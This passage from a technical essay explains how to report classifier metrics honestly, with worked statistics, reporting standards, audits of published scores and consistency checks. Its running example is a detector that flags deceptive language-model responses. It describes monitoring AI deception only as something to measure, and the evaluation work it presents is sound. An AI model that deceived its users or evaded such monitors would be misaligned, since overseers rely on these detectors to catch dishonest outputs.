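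Most teams can't label 96,000 responses, so they enrich the test set with positives. Suppose a team has time to label 100 responses and can choose 50 deceptive and 50 honest ones instead of 8 and 92. If the classifier catches 31 of the 50 deceptive responses, the Wilson interval for recall is 0.48 to 0.74, less than half as wide as with 8. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.90 falls from 0.074 to 0.032. But the team has fewer honest responses for measuring false alarms. One false alarm in 50 gives an interval of 0.4% to 10.5% for the false alarm rate, compared with 0.6% to 7.6% for 2 in 92. The team must also recalculate precision, F1 and accuracy for the prevalence in use.

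The most serious risk in adding positives is bias from how the team finds them. Suppose reviewers look for deceptive responses only among those flagged by an older detector, which catches 60% of them. If a new detector catches 90% of that group but only 30% of the deceptive responses the old one missed, its true recall is 0.66, but its measured recall will be 0.90. More labels from the same source would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Deceptive responses that a team provokes with special prompts can also inflate recall if they are more blatant than the ones that occur in use.

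One remedy is to sample responses at random from every range of the old detector's scores, including the lowest, and weight each sampled response by how many it represents. This removes the bias, but if reviewers read only one in 100 low-scoring responses, a single deceptive one counts as 100 and can dominate the recall estimate.

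## What reporting standards ask for and what papers report

A recall of 0.625 means little unless the reader knows that it is 5 out of 8. Medical journals, machine-learning conferences and AI safety researchers have written checklists to get authors to report details like this. Some of the checklists are mandatory and others are voluntary, and those written for AI evaluations do not always ask for the counts.

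### Guidelines that journals and conferences require

Medical researchers have the least choice about following a reporting guideline. According to McKinney and colleagues, many medical journals now require one, which authors can also use as a checklist when designing a study. TRIPOD+AI covers clinical prediction models, including those built with machine learning. TRIPOD-LLM has items for different kinds of language-model study and task, and FLAIR covers radiology. Metrics Reloaded, which researchers often mention alongside these, is a guide to choosing a metric for an image-analysis problem.

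The best-known reporting standard in machine learning is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which NeurIPS introduced in 2019. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls it perhaps the most successful of its kind. Other conferences have adopted similar checklists, which require authors to describe their models, data, code and experimental procedures clearly. Authors can do this without stating which class they treated as positive when calculating F1.

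### STREAM and the grading of answers

AI developers usually publish a model report, also called a model card or system card, when they release a new model. STREAM is a voluntary standard for how these reports describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the complete version. Information counts only if it is in the model report itself, so a link to the benchmark's original paper gets no credit.

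The standard requires a report to give the number of test items, suitable summary statistics (usually the mean and the maximum), and a measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level if that measure is an interval. Full credit also requires the number of test runs. Evaluators choose the interval method, so a report that gave a Wald interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for 3 correct answers out of 3 would meet the minimum.

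The grading criteria come closest to covering classifiers. When a language model grades written answers, the report must name the model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. For full credit, the report must also give an agreement statistic, such as Cohen's kappa or a Spearman rank correlation.

A single agreement statistic describes a judge poorly. Cohen's kappa between the example classifier and the human reviewers is 0.64, and it would be the same if their labels were swapped. A judge that caught 5 of 7 deceptive responses and raised 3 false alarms among 93 honest ones would therefore also score 0.64, but its recall would be 0.714 instead of 0.625 and its precision 0.625 instead of 0.714. A rank correlation is even less informative about leniency, because a judge that gave every answer an extra point would rank the answers in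 the same order. Correcting a judge's pass rate requires its recall and specificity, and neither can be calculated from these statistics.

STREAM has no criterion for class counts, the positive class or a classifier's threshold. That is reasonable for a standard about model knowledge, since most of the tests it covers have no positive class. The thresholds it mentions are the scores at which a developer would conclude that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. For full credit, a report must also flag scoring details that readers could miss and that could change the results. A careful author might include a judge's threshold among these.

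McCaslin and colleagues expect that much of the standard would apply to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. A version for detectors of deception or harmful requests would need to state the missing items explicitly.

### Safeguards and Evaluation Cards

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, deals with classifiers more directly. According to the proposal, there is no agreed way to judge whether developers' safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends that developers test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, together with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts. Reporting by category would show which risks a filter misses, but it leaves fewer positives in each group, so each rate needs to be reported with the number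 of examples it is based on.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that long reporting forms place a heavy burden on the people who fill them in, repeat work already done for model cards, and have rarely been widely adopted. Their software instead collects published results and benchmark descriptions and arranges them in a common format with no compulsory fields. Each score has a path from the benchmark family down to the subset and metric, so a reader can see that "0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced questions of a 500-question version.

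The software also flags missing settings, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Reporting these settings helps others rerun a test, but it doesn't help readers interpret an F1 of 0.667 from 8 positive cases.

### A checklist for the scores themselves

Baygin and colleagues end their tutorial with a 13-item checklist, which they intend for use alongside standards such as TRIPOD+AI. One item is about regression and another is about agreement between raters. The rest apply to classifiers and cover most of the omissions from published scores described in earlier sections. The table compares the main classifier items with STREAM's criteria.

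| Information | STREAM | Baygin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | Not named | Yes, or a file of predictions |
| Class counts and prevalence | Total number of items only | Yes |
| Positive class | Not named | Yes, for every yes/no metric |
| Threshold | Not named | Yes, with the rule and data used to choose it and any cost ratio |
| Interval | Yes, with confidence level and number of runs | Yes, with the method and the resampling unit |
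| Averaging | Summary over runs | Yes, over classes, folds or people |
| Software | Model version and test settings | Library, version and options such as zero_division |
| Undefined values | Not named | Only through the software options |

Neither list has a rule for what to print when a metric is 0/0. If a paper states its zero_division setting, readers know that some of the zeros in a table might be undefined values, but not which ones. They can identify these from the confusion matrix, because a precision of 0 must be a replacement value if the classifier flagged no examples.

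Both lists have two other gaps that matter for rare behavior. They set no minimum number of positives for reporting a metric, although Gao and Asad and colleagues set one in their own papers. They also don't require reports to explain how the positives were chosen for the test set, even though that choice can bias recall more than any choice of formula. STREAM comes close to requiring this, because a report that uses part of a longer benchmark must explain how the evaluators chose that part.

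### What papers and model reports contain

Audits of published work have mostly looked for measures of uncertainty and found few. Anglin searched PsycINFO, a database of psychology research, for peer-reviewed articles whose abstracts mentioned large language models together with either F1 or both precision and recall. Fewer than half of the articles that reported such metrics gave a confidence interval or standard error. Anglin describes the search as informal and gives no exact count, so the result is a rough indication for psychology alone.

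Researchers who use language models as judges also commonly report the raw verdicts without correcting for the judges' errors or giving an interval, according to Fiedler, who cites Lee and colleagues.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) is a larger audit of what authors conclude from scores without error bars. It examined 347 papers from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a medical imaging society. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumor. More than 80% put the best method's result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test to support their claims.

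The typical gap between the best and second-best classifier was 0.01 in accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images, so the gap amounted to five images. From each paper's accuracies and test-set size, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the top method was no better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58%. For a gap of 0.01 to be convincing, the test set would have to be at least eight times as large, or about 4,000 images.

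The estimates depend on how often two methods are right about the same images. The papers did not report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other data, and their conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values. Authors could make these assumptions unnecessary by reporting the two disagreement counts that McNemar's test uses.

Model reports from the large AI companies have gaps too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts first judged each criterion separately, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object before publication.

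Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met partly or fully by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include full details of how the evaluators prompted the models and a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. No report did well across all the criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

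All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only the other two gave human experts' scores, so no report gave both. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows ordinary practice at the time rather than failure to follow a known standard.

Leaving out a detail of the method can change what a result means. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, in a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which a model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The first format may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models.

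In the broadest audit, Ghosh and colleagues used their own software to examine about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

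None of these audits counted how many papers print a confusion matrix. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, write that authors rarely print one. Baygin and colleagues have planned a check of the reported scores in 200 articles but have not carried it out.

### Working back from the scores to the counts

Readers can sometimes recover a missing confusion matrix. If a paper reports only an F1 of 0.667 on 100 responses, 1,325 confusion matrices are possible. If it also reports that 8 of the responses were deceptive and 92 honest, only five are possible.

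| Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.92 |

An accuracy of 0.95 then leaves only the example classifier's confusion matrix. Without the class counts, six matrices would fit both the F1 and the accuracy, with recalls from 0.5 to 1.

Fazekas and Kovács developed a test that checks whether any confusion matrix could produce a paper's reported scores. With known class counts, a confusion matrix has only two free numbers, the true positives and the true negatives. The test looks for pairs of these numbers that reproduce every reported score to within rounding. To save time, it steps through the possible values for the smaller class and calculates which values for the larger class would fit. If no pair fits, something in the paper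 is wrong or unexplained. The test handles 20 common scores and is available in a Python package called mlscorecheck.

In one example, a test set has 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, which allows about six million combinations of true-positive and true-negative counts. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are negative) of 0.9401. Only two combinations fit these scores, with 743 true positives and either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. If the accuracy is 0.6811 instead, none fits.

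The test is especially sensitive for recall when there are few positives. With 8 positives, recall can take only nine values, so a reported recall of 0.70 cannot come from a single run over the whole set. The figure may be an average of several runs, a result that leaves out some cases, or a typing error.

Some impossible results can be found without a search. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it has to lie between them. One case constructed by Baygin and colleagues has an accuracy of 0.95 with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, which cannot happen on one test set. In another case, the reported accuracy of 0.9133 lies between the recall of 0.8400 and the specificity of 0.9400 but is still impossible. With 50 positives and 150 negatives, those rates mean 42 and 141 correct decisions, which give an accuracy of 0.9150.

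Reporting more decimals can greatly reduce the number of possible counts that fit a set of scores. Baygin and colleagues found nine pairs of true-positive and true-negative counts compatible with an accuracy of 0.89, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on 100 positives and 900 negatives. When they wrote the same scores to four decimals, only one pair was compatible. Padding a rounded score with a zero is worse than leaving it rounded, because it can make a correct result appear inconsistent. For example, a recall of 25 out of 30 is 0.833 to three decimals but 0.8333 to four, so 0.8330 would not match the counts.

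### What a failed check means

Fazekas and Kovács describe the inconsistencies they find as certain, since their test involves no statistical inference. But the test establishes only that the scores do not fit the assumed experiment, and the error may be in the assumption. For this reason, mlscorecheck rejected the correct fold averages described earlier but accepted them under the setting for means over folds. Baygin and colleagues therefore sort results into four classes: consistent, consistent within rounding, inconsistent and not assessable. Scores tested under the wrong kind of averaging belong in the "not assessable" class.

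Fazekas and Kovács allow for this by testing both kinds of averaging when a paper does not specify which it used. Scores averaged over folds are much harder to check because each fold has its own two unknown counts. Five folds with about ten positives and ten negatives each give roughly 10 billion combinations. Integer linear programming avoids trying them all, but it works only for accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy. It cannot check fold-averaged F1 scores, which can be badly biased when positives are rare.

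The method has exposed real errors. Several papers had reported almost perfect prediction of premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, using a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative records. One gave an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 under five-fold cross-validation. There are 918 ways to divide the records into five folds, and Fazekas and Kovács found that none of them could produce these scores.

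The three scores also suggest what went wrong. Because accuracy is an average weighted by prevalence, the prevalence is roughly

(accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity),

which here is (−0.0286)/(−0.0594), or 0.48. In the real data it is 0.13. The researchers had used a program that invents extra positive records resembling the real ones, which raised the number of positives to 244. With 262 negatives, that is a prevalence of 0.48. The paper did not make clear whether the invented records were also in the test folds, but the scores are possible if they were. In that case the model was tested on near-copies of its training data. An earlier group had reached the same conclusion about 11 such papers by rebuilding each one's method, which takes far more work.

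In other fields the problem was that papers did not state which negatives they counted. Programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina are usually tested on the same 20 images, where a dark border outside the circular view makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some researchers count the border as correctly classified negatives, which raises accuracy and specificity, and others leave it out. Fazekas and Kovács had earlier checked the scores in 100 papers on tracing these vessels. About 30% of the scores matched neither method and each of the rest matched exactly one, so the papers had been ranking programs by scores that were not comparable.

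They also looked at the ten most cited papers in a survey of skin-lesion classifiers. Of the seven that gave enough detail to test, two had consistent scores, three had a few impossible sets of scores that may be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One of the last two had averaged its scores over both classes, weighted by class size, which makes "sensitivity" equal to accuracy.

A paper can pass the check and still be wrong, because wrong counts usually produce possible scores. The check also cannot detect mislabelled cases. It is most useful to reviewers, who can run it in minutes and ask the authors about anything that fails. It is unnecessary when a paper reports the four counts.

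### A short compulsory core

Checklists make more work for authors and readers. A developer that reported ten benchmarks under STREAM would have to address around 20 criteria for each, and few readers would finish the report. Authors under deadline pressure may fill in the easy items and skip the rest. McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce this work with a three-page template, and they say that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. Ghosh and colleagues use software to gather the information and present it in separate displays for researchers and other readers. But the software can gather only published information, and their own audit found that developers leave out most of the basic settings.

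A short list of requirements that journals and conferences enforced would probably do more good than a long optional one. The first item should be the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), with the positive class named. They fit on one line, and readers can use them to calculate accuracy, recall, precision, F1, balanced accuracy, MCC and the Wilson intervals, and to see which of these metrics are undefined. Developers can publish the counts even when a test contains dangerous content, because the counts reveal nothing that needs to be withheld.

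The counts don't show how the authors chose the threshold, where the positive cases came from, who labelled them, or whether several cases share a source, such as repeated attempts at one task. Only the authors know these details. Readers also need the scores to calculate an AUROC. For a small test set, a file with one score and one label per case is enough, without the text of the responses.

Confidence intervals belong in the core, though the case for them is less clear because readers could compute most of them from the counts. Most readers won't do the calculation, and an interval from 0.31 to 0.86 shows why they shouldn't read much into a recall of 0.625.

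The text below is such a report for the example classifier. The sampling, threshold rule and software are assumptions for illustration. All intervals are 95%.

| Entry | Reported |
|---|---|
| Test set | 100 responses to different prompts, sampled at random; 8 deceptive, 92 honest; labelled by human reviewers |
| Positive class | Deceptive |
| Counts | 5 true positives, 3 false negatives, 2 false positives, 90 true negatives |
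| Threshold | Set on separate responses for a false-positive rate below 5%, then frozen |
| Recall | 5/8 = 0.625 (Wilson, 0.31 to 0.86) |
| Precision | 5/7 = 0.714 (Wilson, 0.36 to 0.92, taking the 7 flags as fixed) |
| False-positive rate | 2/92 = 0.022 (Wilson, 0.006 to 0.076) |
| AUROC | 0.90; 662 of 736 pairs in the right order, no ties (DeLong with logit, 0.69 to 0.97) |
| Undefined entries | None |
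| Software | scikit-learn 1.9.1, zero_division set to NaN |

The line on undefined entries matters when the authors break the results down. Suppose one task had 25 honest responses and no deceptive ones, and the classifier flagged one of them. The entries would be "recall undefined (0 of 0)", "precision 0 (0 of 1)", "false-positive rate 0.04 (1 of 25)" and "AUROC undefined (no pairs)". By default, scikit-learn would print 0 for both recall and precision, although only the precision was measured.
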